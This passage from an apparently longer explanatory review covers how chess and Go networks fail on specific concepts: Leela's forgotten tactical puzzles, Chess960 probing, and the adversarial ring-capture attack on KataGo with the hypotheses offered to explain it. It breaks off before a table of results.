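Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten when an earlier layer finds the solution but the final output does not. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles using the same criteria that gave them 23,601 solved puzzles. They also required the network to give more than 50 percent probability to each of the player's later moves in the solution, once the earlier moves had been played.

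Both sets contain only puzzles that are hard to judge without looking ahead, so the ratio between them overstates how common forgetting is. The network solved 88.6 percent of a more general collection of 10,000 puzzles, and the published results imply that it forgot roughly 450. Readouts from several other Leela networks also show forgetting, so it does not seem to be specific to one network.

In 87.3 percent of forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and the network usually picks a quiet move instead. In 45.6 percent, the winning line ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

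The value output does much better, provided it is given the position one move later. In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, it gives the player a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. In the example above, it gives Black a 99.8 percent chance of winning after the queen capture and a 0.3 percent chance after the retreat.

Before either move, however, the value output gave Black a 1.4 percent chance of winning and a 96 percent chance of losing. The network evaluates the position correctly after the sacrifice, but in the original position both its policy and its value are wrong.

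### Why the solution disappears

An early layer might have arrived at the right move by chance. The queen capture on f1, for example, already had a probability of 46 percent at layer 0, where the readout favors captures in general. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles.

The effects were similar to those for solved puzzles but somewhat smaller. The landing square of the follow-up still had an unusually large influence. In 61.6 percent of cases, removing the single attention entry that links the two landing squares had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 entries together. In the example, removing that entry cut the probability of the winning move from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. Probes predicted the follow-up with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. Some of that gap comes from the puzzles themselves,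 because probes trained on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

These tests make luck an unlikely explanation for the set as a whole, but they do not show how much each solution depends on look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues selected puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at layer 13. When they cut the one attention entry, that move no longer ranked first in 29.9 percent of these puzzles. In the rest, other routes through the network were enough to keep it first.

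Sandmann and colleagues think that a learned preference for safe play pushes the solution out. To measure such preferences, they took concepts such as king safety from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation and calculated, for each layer,

preference for c = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move m. Suppose a layer gives 60 percent to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 40 percent to one that lowers it by 10. Its preference for king safety is then 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. Early and middle layers favored attacking moves. Later ones put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

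To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers pushed the network the other way. On 10,000 positions from ordinary games, they calculated which change in the activations would most increase a given preference, and averaged the answers into a single direction v. They then altered the activations h for every square:

new h = h + α · (average length of h) · v

A negative α weakens the preference. The best setting, α = −0.5 at layer 13, weakened the concern with the opponent's threats. It raised the share of the 10,000 general puzzles that the network solved from 88.6 to 92.5 percent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, which had not been used to choose it. Random directions had much less effect.

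This is good evidence that a less cautious network would solve most forgotten puzzles, but weaker evidence that caution originally suppressed each solution. Puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks, so almost any change that makes the network more aggressive should help. With the same setting, the network also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved, which had no earlier solution to suppress.

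Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their directions simply promote captures, checks and sacrifices. Three of the four safety-related concepts worked clearly better than their association with such moves would predict. Even when the intervention was as early as layer 2, about three quarters of the resulting gain appeared only in the final layer, which also suggests that the end of the network is important. How the network implements the preference is still unknown.

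Removing the final layer would not help either, since it adds about 600 rating points over the layer before it. Caution is usually right in ordinary games, but the policy also seems to play cautiously where a sacrifice would win.

### What changes when search is added

Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on the forgotten puzzles with the settings from the network's own training. On average, the search put 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move, and that move was its top choice in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. AlphaZero-style training teaches the policy to match the search's choices, so if these positions had come up in training, the network would have received the correct move as its target. The fault therefore lies in how the network generalizes from the positions it did see.

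In actual play, Leela's engine searches before it moves. This table shows how often it plays the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles, and how often it does so with a policy read from layer 13 instead of the final layer:

| Visits | Normal policy | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
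| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With a single visit, the engine plays the policy's top move, so it fails every forgotten puzzle by definition. Eight visits are enough to solve more than half. The final layer increases the number of visits needed to find the right move, but by 2,048 visits the difference is tiny. On puzzles that the network already solves, the normal policy is better, especially with very few visits.

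Search succeeds here because the policy rarely gives the correct move a probability near zero. The median is 15.9 percent, so the search tries that move early. The value output then rates the resulting position as winning, which leads the search to visit the move more often. The network fails forgotten puzzles when it plays without search, but a normal amount of search solves nearly all of them.

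With the training settings, the search missed the solution in 49 of the 8,648 puzzles. In most of these, the value output rated the position as losing even after the correct move, so the search gave that move few visits. More search corrects a bad policy much more readily than a bad value, which matters for Go programs that misjudge whole groups of stones.

### Chess from shuffled starting positions

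A concept may also work in familiar positions and fail in new ones. Chess960 can test this because it shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces but keeps the aims of chess. Memorized openings lose their value, but a knight on a well-protected advanced square (an outpost) is still strong.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess without search. They put its rating at 2750 in ordinary chess, which is grandmaster level but not superhuman, and closer to amateur level in Chess960.

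They looked at six concepts, including knight outposts and control of the center. For ordinary chess, they drew on a published suite of 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by strategic theme. For Chess960, they had strong players label 240 positions from high-level games, 40 for each concept. They then trained three kinds of probe on the network's activations. The most accurate kind looks for a sparse set of weights, and it gave these results:

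| Concept | Trained and tested on ordinary chess | Trained on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Center control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
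| Pawn play in the center | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

Probes trained on ordinary chess are less accurate on Chess960, but the figures Lomasov and colleagues report show a smaller drop than the 10 to 20 percent they describe. Across the three kinds of probe and six concepts, accuracy falls by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6, and only four of the 18 drops reach 10 points. Relative to the original accuracy, the drops range from 2 to 15 percent.

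Lomasov and colleagues conclude from this that the network relies on memorized patterns and does not understand the concepts. The drop is probably real, since all 18 comparisons point the same way, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A probe trained on ordinary chess may have learned a correlate of outposts, such as a typical pawn structure. When that structure is missing, the probe can fail even if the network still represents the outpost correctly.

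New probes trained on Chess960 could pick up whatever signal the network uses there, but they did worse than the transferred probes in nine of the 18 comparisons, including all six for logistic regression, a standard linear method. The network might represent the concepts less clearly in Chess960, but a shortage of training data would be expected to produce the same result. With a fifth of the positions held back for testing, only 192 remained to fit a probe on 1,024 activations.

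The small sample also makes the individual scores imprecise. An accuracy of 75 percent on 240 positions has a margin of error of about 5 points. If the test for each concept used its 40 positions and 40 others, the margin would be nearly 10 points. The ordinary and Chess960 positions come from different collections with different labelers, so differences in labeling may account for part of the drop.

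Lomasov and colleagues also report that accuracy fell across the network's 18 layers. It was usually between 70 and 85 percent in layers 2 to 5, but between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15. They interpret this as a drift from human concepts toward "alien representations". But AlphaZero's probe scores for threats and material also fell in later layers, and that does not show that the network had lost those concepts. In Hex, probes best detected patterns that matter for long-term plans in the middle layers, and patterns that decide the game immediately in the final layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the final layers may favor information directly relevant to the next move.

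One of the three probes could in principle have found a more complicated encoding of the concepts, because it was a small neural network that read all 79 of the model's input tokens together. Its scores also fell in the late layers. But it took nearly 81,000 activations as input, had very few examples to learn from, and was already the least accurate of the three on ordinary chess, so the drop is weak evidence that the late layers no longer encoded the concepts.

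The network's weak play in Chess960 is better evidence of a failure to generalize, because it is measured from moves rather than probes, but it doesn't show which concept is at fault. A network could recognize every outpost and still lose because it miscalculates tactics when the pieces are arranged in unfamiliar ways. Distinguishing a faulty concept from faulty calculation would require tests like those in Hex, using Chess960 positions where the best move depends on one concept.

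### Naming atari and judging the move

Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, ran controlled tests of this kind on a Go program that can also name the concept. They started with LoGos, a 7-billion-parameter language model that other researchers had trained to recommend and explain Go moves. They then trained it further to label moves with Go terms and estimate win rates.

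The tests concern atari, the threat to capture a group by leaving it with a single liberty. An atari is often sente, meaning that the opponent must answer it or suffer a serious loss. But if the threatened stones are worth little, the opponent can give them up and play somewhere more valuable.

Chen and colleagues built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone. In the first position of each pair, move A is atari and worth playing. Moving the stone gives the threatened group another liberty, so A is no longer atari and becomes a bad move. Another 500 positions contain a real atari that the opponent should ignore. In every position there is also a good alternative, move B. KataGo supplied the reference win rates:

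| Position | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| A is atari and the opponent must answer | 48.0% | 52.9% |
| One stone moved, A is not atari | 4.6% | 48.6% |
| A is atari but the opponent can ignore it | 3.8% | 47.9% |

The model labeled A correctly in both halves of only 14.6 percent of pairs, and in 58.1 percent it labeled A as atari in both halves. It labeled A as atari in 72.7 percent of the positions where that was true and in 59.6 percent of those where it was false, so moving the decisive stone made little difference to the label. Recognition was also lower for larger threatened groups, falling from 69.8 percent for two stones to 58.0 percent for five or more.

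The model's judgment of the moves was harder to test, because it often estimated win rates near zero or near 100 percent for both moves. Chen and colleagues counted a preference only when one estimate was above 50 percent and the other below. By that standard, the model could usually reject a third move that was plainly bad. But where A was not atari, it correctly favored B in 19.5 percent of the cases with a clear preference (about 17 out of 87).

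The model's labels and preferences tended to go together, even when both were wrong. In positions where A was not atari, the model favored A in 90.8 percent of clear cases if it had labeled A atari, and in 50.0 percent if it had not. Where A was a real atari that the opponent could ignore, the model wrongly favored A in about 19 of 26 clear cases if it had correctly labeled A atari, and in 5 of 19 if it had not.

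These are small numbers from one model, and most comparisons produced no clear preference. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the label influences the win rate. Something else in the position, such as a group that looks short of liberties, could lead the model both to label the move atari and to overrate it.

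## How superhuman Go programs lose ring-shaped groups

Search corrected nearly all the mistakes that Leela's chess network made in tactical puzzles. In Go, Wang and colleagues found that KataGo makes a mistake that search often fails to correct, even at ten million visits per move. KataGo builds a large ring of connected stones, called a cyclic group, around some of the opponent's stones, lets the opponent surround the ring, and loses all of it in one capture. The researchers did not know about this weakness when they started, and found it by training a program to beat KataGo in any way it could.

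### Training a program against one opponent

The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its one advantage was that it could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the outputs, as anyone who downloads KataGo can, but it could not see the network's weights. Those weights stayed fixed, so KataGo, the victim, did not learn from its losses.

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary in games against KataGo. Unlike in self-play, they used only the positions where it was the adversary's turn, so that the adversary would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

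The adversary also uses a different search. An ordinary engine predicts the opponent's replies with its own network, as if the opponent played the same way it does. The adversary's search chooses its own moves by the usual score, but when it is KataGo's turn, it runs KataGo's network and samples a move from the resulting policy.

This leads the adversary to favor traps. Suppose a move wins the game unless KataGo finds one reply, and KataGo's policy gives that reply a probability of 5 percent. An ordinary search would soon find the reply and rate the trap close to −1, the value of a certain loss. The adversary's search gives the trap a 95 percent chance of working and rates it at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90.

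The prediction is exact only when the victim plays without search. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search at each of its turns, but that multiplies the compute needed by the victim's number of visits, and the version without the full search was good enough for most purposes.

The adversary's network started with random weights and would have lost every game to a strong opponent. It could still learn something from those losses, because KataGo's training method also teaches a network to predict the score and the owner of each point. To give the adversary a chance of winning, the researchers used a curriculum of 28 stages. The curriculum began with a very early copy of KataGo without search and moved to a later copy each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary beat the strongest copy without search, the researchers gradually raised the victim's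 search from 2 visits to 131,072, requiring a 75 percent win rate at each step.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still affect the result, and trained a new adversary against this patched version.

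In a comment under *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, one of the researchers recalls that the team considered canceling the second run and let it continue only because some processors were idle. The adversary began to win a few days later.

After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was winning when KataGo played without search. It did so by attacking large groups that were short of liberties but not necessarily ring-shaped, usually with many single stones around them that KataGo could have captured. This almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps onward, the adversary mostly attacked rings, but it struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps. By then it was setting traps in which KataGo's last chance to escape came several moves before the capture, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect the danger.

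The training took about 2,220 GPU-days, or 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary played about a million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo, but many of its games took a lot of computation because KataGo was searching deeply. A copy of the adversary saved when its training had used 7.6 percent as much computation as KataGo's already won 94 percent of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

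### How a ring dies

A simplified position shows the danger. X marks Black stones, O marks White stones, and a and b are empty points:

```
.  O  O  O  O  O  O  O  .
O  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  O
O  X  O  O  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  O  .  O  .  O  X  a
O  X  O  O  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  O
.  O  O  O  b  O  O  O  .
```

The White stones in the middle have two eyes, so Black can't capture them. Black's ring of 20 stones has no eyes, and its only liberties are a and b. If White plays at a, the ring is in atari. If Black then extends to b, the ring gains at most one new liberty, so White can capture the whole ring on the next move, unless Black can connect to other stones or capture part of the White wall. A human who counts the ring's two liberties sees that it is in serious trouble.

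The inner stones don't have to be alive for the attack to work. They looked dead for most of a game that FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* presents as typical. KataGo played Black, with 1,600 visits per move, against an earlier version of the adversary. The commentary is by Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player (6 dan), and several of the researchers belong to FAR AI, a research organization.

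White opens with odd, inferior moves. By move 9, KataGo, playing Black, estimates its chance of winning at over 90 percent, and a strong human would also think Black was well ahead.

At move 20, White starts to build a square of four stones in an area where Black is strong. A human would judge the square dead and expect Black to collect it at the end of the game. White plays its other moves close to the edge, leaving Black in control of the center. Pelrine suspects that this helps White later, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in an area where it is already strong.

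At move 74, White begins to use the dead stones. Over more than 100 moves, it surrounds the Black stones in the upper left, which have formed a closed loop. A human would now see that Black's loop needs attention. The loop is much larger than the square inside it, but it too can run out of liberties.

Black's last chance comes at move 189. Pelrine marks a simple move that would save the ring and keep an enormous lead. He thinks that anyone playing at KataGo's usual level would find it easily, and that even someone who had played for only a few months might. KataGo plays elsewhere, and the ring can no longer escape. The game continues for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

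### What more search changes

The fully trained adversary used 600 visits per move. Against KataGo without the passing patch, it had these results:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already well above the best humans at 512 visits. At ten million, it does nearly 17,000 times as much search as the adversary and needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The 72 percent win rate comes from only 50 games and has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the difference between the last two rows may be due to chance. But the adversary clearly wins less often when KataGo uses millions of visits than when it uses 4,096.

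More search also helps KataGo in individual positions. Pelrine selected ten games that KataGo had lost to the earlier version of the adversary while using 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. KataGo ranked a winning move first in five of these positions with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

The adversary partly compensated by setting longer traps. In a sample of 25 wins against low-search victims, KataGo's last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 wins by the fully trained adversary against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. KataGo also chose a losing move in all five positions taken from games it had lost with a million visits, even when it searched each position with a billion visits.

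If the network rates the ring as safe in nearly every position that the search reaches, the search tends to give few visits to moves that would save it until the capture is close enough to appear in the tree. Unlimited search would not have this problem, because in principle it would solve every position.

### Confidence just before the capture

For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

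Much of that confidence is reasonable. In Pelrine's annotated game, Black was winning until move 189, provided that it played the right moves. The estimate was too high because KataGo was not going to play them. After the decisive mistake, the position is lost, but KataGo may keep reporting a near-certain win for several moves. This later error is more troubling for anyone who uses the engine to analyze a game, because the estimate is then wrong even for a player who would make no further mistakes.

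The collapse is not always a single drop. FAR AI describes a game in which KataGo, with 4,096 visits, made these estimates:

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The adversary captured the group at move 273 and won by 140.5 points. Both sides were contesting a ko at the time, a local fight in which the players keep recapturing a single stone. The search may have found the capture on some turns and missed it on others. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly in this stretch and were less extreme.

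### Beating KataGo without playing well

The adversary plays poorly against humans, so Wang and colleagues had not simply found a more efficient way to train a strong Go program. In FAR AI's *Human games*, Tony Wang, the study's lead author and a Go novice, beats it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 points as White. During a month on KGS, a public Go server, the adversary played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a beginner's level.

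The results therefore form a circle:

adversary beats KataGo → KataGo beats professionals → professionals beat novices → a novice beats the adversary

If playing strength were transitive, there could be no circle of players in which each beats the next. Wang and colleagues looked for one because it would show that a program was exploiting a specific weakness rather than being better at the game. They had some reason to doubt they would find one, since earlier researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger.

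The human tests were flawed because the adversary's search still modeled its opponent as KataGo, so it predicted the wrong moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have helped much, because the adversary also did badly against some other versions of KataGo. This is a guess, but a program with a good general grasp of Go wouldn't need an exact model of its opponent to beat a novice.

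The adversary's losses to KataGo also suggest that it can do little besides set the trap. In the sample games that FAR AI published, it lost to KataGo at 4,096 visits by 155.5 and 231.5 points. It gives away most of the board to set up the ring, so if the ring survives, it has almost nothing left. It also wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the sizes on which it builds rings.

Pelrine examined ten of the earlier version's losses. In every game, it had built a ring or come within one stone of doing so. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but let it escape. In the other six, KataGo broke out or connected the ring to another group. These moves may not show that KataGo had noticed the danger, because most were also natural ways to finish a game it was winning easily.

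An early, much weaker copy of KataGo resisted the pre-ring attacks better than the strongest copy did, which raised the same problem of interpretation. Pelrine found no sign that the weaker copy evaluated the positions more accurately. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, much as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. A stronger player skips defensive moves it considers unnecessary, which is efficient only if it evaluates the group correctly.

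### Playing the attack by hand

Pelrine studied the adversary's games until he could carry out the attack himself. He then played without computer assistance against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available on KGS at the time. He won 14 of 15 games. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

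He also won after giving JBXKata005 three, five and nine handicap stones. With nine stones, a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo received a two-stone handicap in his 2026 match against KataGo.

In one game, Pelrine, playing White, beat a newer KataGo network that was searching 100,000 visits per move. By move 36 he had a small group in the upper right for Black to surround. By move 95 he had arranged the position so that Black's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring, which was sound as long as Black defended the ring later. By move 122 White had surrounded the ring, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save any of its stones in that part of the board.

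In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had many holes when he completed it at move 141. JBXKata005 could easily have made two eyes or captured important White stones, but it did neither and resigned at move 227.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the discovery, reduces the method to a short recipe:

1. Make a small group inside the engine's territory, with barely enough room to live.
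2. Let the engine surround it, and loosely surround the engine's stones in turn.
3. Start filling the ring's liberties, even if a count suggests that you will lose the race.
4. Ignore the engine's moves elsewhere unless they pose a real threat, and close in.

The instructions are short, but following them takes skill. The player has to keep the ring from escaping, work out which threats need an answer, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. According to the post, most readers probably could not do it, since Pelrine is about as strong at Go as an international master is at chess. Trapping the ring takes a much better player than saving it, which a novice could do in many of these positions.

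### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other programs

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without retraining, against two other Go engines at superhuman settings. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). In these games, the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies.

These win rates are low for an attack but remarkable for such a weak player. Under the Elo formula, a player who wins 3.5 percent of games is about 575 points weaker than the opponent. Based on Wang and colleagues' estimate of ELF's strength, this would make the adversary close in strength to the best human player, but its games on KGS place it among beginners.

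The evidence suggests that the other engines judge rings no better than KataGo does, despite the low win rates. Wu tested positions with rings on Leela Zero, ELF and another AlphaZero-style program, MiniGo, and reported in a comment under the post that all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand at 100,000 visits and won six of nine games against it at 4,096. Other players have since used the attack successfully against ELF, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese engine FineArt.

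A better explanation is that the adversary had fit its play too closely to KataGo's move choices. An experienced Go player argues this in a comment under *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*. When an engine is far ahead, many moves win about equally well, and different engines choose different ones. The adversary left escape routes that KataGo was unlikely to take, sometimes even after the adversary was winning. Another engine could take one by chance and save its ring without having evaluated it any better than KataGo did. Human attackers usually close every escape route once they are winning, so their attacks should work against a wider range of engines.

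All of these programs use AlphaZero-style training and the same general type of network, so the results don't show that every possible Go program would have the weakness.

### Did a human really beat the engine?

Pelrine relied on suggestions from another program, according to VICE's *A human amateur beat a top Go-playing AI using a simple trick*, so one might object that a computer beat KataGo and Pelrine merely played its moves. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before their adversary did, despite KataGo's years of public use. Finding it took about a million games and far more computing power than an ordinary player has.

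The objection is right about the discovery, but it applies much less to Pelrine's games. He could not have memorized a winning sequence for each game, because the engine's replies varied and so did the starting positions when he gave handicap stones. He had to remember a general plan, recognize when it applied, and adapt it to each new position. Pelrine told reporters that learning it was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult", according to Mezha.Media.

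Human players also prepare with computers. A chess player who uses an engine to find a flaw in an opponent's favorite opening, and then wins by exploiting it, still gets credit for the win. The comparison is imperfect because a flaw in a champion's opening would rarely help a much weaker player and would probably work only once. Pelrine could use the same plan repeatedly because a frozen network doesn't learn from a defeat. KataGo could improve only after Wu added ring positions to its training in December 2022.

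## Why the networks misjudge ring-shaped groups

KataGo judges most groups far better than any professional does, but it misjudges groups that form rings. Its creator, David Wu, gave the most detailed explanation in early 2023, in comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He suggested that the network had learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups that branch but counts each liberty several times when a group closes into a ring, which makes the group look much safer than it is.

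### How a count can go wrong on a ring

Each convolutional layer in KataGo's network updates the activations at a point using only that point and the eight points around it. Information about a liberty on the far side of a group therefore has to travel through many layers. Pooling steps also summarize the whole board at once, but these summaries don't show which liberties belong to which group.

Wu thinks training could easily produce a simple rule for estimating a group's liberties. Each stone adds its own liberties to the number it receives from the stone behind it, then passes the total to the next stone in the group. A second set of numbers travels in the opposite direction. A stone's estimate for the whole group is its own liberties plus the numbers it receives from both sides.

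The following example is much simpler than anything a real network would compute. Take a line of 20 connected stones, numbered 1 to 20, in which no two stones touch the same liberty. Stones 3, 8, 13 and 18 have one liberty each and the others have none, so the true count is 4.

Stone 10 has no liberties of its own. The liberty at stone 8 reaches it after two rounds, the one at stone 13 after three, the one at stone 3 after seven, and the one at stone 18 after eight. The total is then 4, and it stays at 4 because there is nothing beyond the ends of the line to add.

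Now bend the line until stone 20 touches stone 1, and keep the same four liberties. Numbers that used to stop at the ends keep going and pass stone 10 again:

| Rounds | Total at stone 10, line | Total at stone 10, ring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 |
| 40 | 4 | 16 |

After 40 rounds, the numbers have gone around the ring twice in each direction. Eight liberties have been counted from each side, for a total of 16, when the true count is 4. For a ring of n stones with L liberties, the total after T rounds is about 2TL/n. If the White stones around this ring had seven liberties, Black, with only four, would lose the race to capture, but a count of 16 would make it look like an easy win for Black.

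In this example, the count is correct after ten rounds and goes wrong because the rounds continue. The example is therefore also evidence against another suggestion from the same discussion, that convolutional networks may fail because information spreads too slowly for them to take in a large ring. The KataGo network in Wang and colleagues' main experiments has 40 blocks of layers, enough for information to cross the board and come back.

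KataGo has no particular trouble with the ring of stones around a single-point eye, although the formula predicts even more trouble with small rings, because the numbers go around them more often. Wu's explanation is that a few layers are enough to recognize such a small shape as a whole. Eyes also come up constantly, and the network has to recognize them anyway to determine whether a group has two. A real network evidently doesn't apply one rule to every group. It also doesn't have to repeat the same step 40 times, because each layer has its own weights.

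To count a large ring's liberties correctly, the network would have to keep track of which ones it had already counted. Code that explores a set of connected points needs a similar record. Without a list of the points it has visited, it works on branching structures but goes around loops forever. Wu argues that keeping track of counted liberties would use some of the network's capacity but improve its evaluation of only a tiny share of training positions.

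### Breaking the ring

The post's author doubted that this fully explains the misjudgments, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems involving groups with internal liberties. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, so the hypothesis predicts that KataGo would solve them.

He had also edited positions in which KataGo was badly wrong. In some edits, he broke the ring with a crosscut, a small square with Black stones on one diagonal and White stones on the other. Neither pair of stones is connected, so Black's group no longer closes on itself, but the White stones inside still can't get out. KataGo consistently misjudged the positions with an intact ring and judged the ones with a crosscut correctly. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the stones inside.

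This is strong evidence that the closed loop triggers the error, since the edits kept the other tactical features that seemed relevant. It is weaker evidence about how the networks count, because a network that misjudged safety in some other way, such as by treating any large enclosed area as secure, might also recover when the loop is broken.

Wang and colleagues looked for the effect inside the network. They used three pairs of positions, one built by hand and two based on real games. Within each pair, they changed the color of one stone or two adjacent stones, or moved one stone one point, so that the ring was complete in one version and broken or unfinished in the other. The changes did not affect which groups were alive or dead, the liberty counts or the best next moves. In the hand-built pair and one of the others, many versions of the KataGo network still evaluated the two positions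 very differently.

The researchers then compared the activations layer by layer. At layer 26, two or three of the network's 256 channels differed across the whole 19-by-19 board. They found nothing comparable in earlier layers. The same channels stood out when they kept the position fixed and compared the original network with a later one trained on rings.

Two further comparisons make it unlikely that these channels respond to just any change on the board. When the ring was alive for other reasons, the difference was still visible but fainter. When the ring was already broken and the researchers changed an irrelevant stone, the channels showed nothing unusual.

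These channels are roughly halfway through the network, which fits the counting hypothesis because a number needs many layers to travel around a large ring. But any judgment about a large group would take many layers to form. A faulty liberty count should also be most visible on the ring's stones, whereas these channels changed everywhere. Wang and colleagues report that the sign of the activations depends on whose turn it is, so the channels may reflect which player is ahead, which would be a result of the miscount rather than the miscount itself. They also warn that these channels may not be the root cause, since some differences between the original and retrained networks appear earlier, especially from about layer 21. They did not test whether altering the channels would change KataGo's evaluation.

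Another difficulty for the hypothesis is that KataGo often still expects to win shortly before a capture. Its input marks groups with one, two or three liberties, so the network has the correct count by then. Either the inflated count outweighs the correct one, or the error involves something broader than liberties, such as whether the ring can still make eyes.

Wu said he was more than 70 percent confident in the general idea that convolution and a shortage of examples are the main causes, even if the details turn out to be wrong. He also called the counting mechanism a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

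Nobody is known to have recovered the full algorithm from the network since then. Haoxing Du had studied Leela Zero's network while at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Du wrote in the same discussion that one group at Redwood had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but had made little progress. Still, Du expected that a rough explanation of the ring attack would not be hard to find. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) examines Leela Zero's activations in detail, but it focuses on how the network reads ladders.

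The full algorithm may be less tidy than the worked example. In a comment under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu mentions positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is in atari. He takes this as a sign that networks build up layers of rules of thumb that nearly always work, rather than learning one general method of counting. If so, double counting on rings may be only one of several faults in how they judge large groups.

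### Go networks with transformers

If convolution were essential to the problem, a network without it shouldn't misjudge these groups. A transformer, for example, can pass information between any two points on the board in a single layer, so it doesn't have to count by relaying numbers from stone to stone. Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better, and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go.

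In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program built on a 16-layer vision transformer, a type of network originally developed for images. They used a training method close to KataGo's, with only games that the program played against itself. Training took the equivalent of 563 days on a single V100 graphics processor.

The program is weaker than a convolutional one with the same number of visits. But at 32,768 visits per move, it won two of three games against professionals, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans. On its page about the experiment, FAR AI describes the program at that setting as just short of superhuman.

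The transformer-based program also loses ring-shaped groups. With 65,536 visits, it lost 78 percent of its games to a version of Wang and colleagues' adversary that had trained further against it. With 512 visits, it lost 2.5 percent of its games to the original adversary, which plays like a beginner and had never trained against a transformer. The program misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board, and a human expert could carry out the attack by hand.

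Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve it. Their result means that convolution alone cannot explain the failure. It is still compatible with double counting in KataGo, because a transformer could learn a similar shortcut, or a different one that also fails on rings.

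The network's design still seems to affect how severe the problem is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) compared two Go networks with ten blocks of layers each. One was entirely convolutional, while the other had three transformer blocks placed among seven convolutional ones. Both were trained on the same million games between strong human players on the Tygem server.

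The researchers took 24 games in which the adversary had formed a ring against KataGo, and asked each network to predict who would own each point at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. A network that always predicted 0 would have an error of 1, since the right answers are −1 or 1. The size of the errors suggests that the average covers mainly the stones in the ring. If so, the convolutional network was confidently wrong about those stones, and the mixed network did no better on average than if it had always predicted 0.

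Each network then played against the adversary from positions in those 24 games, with 30 games from each starting position:

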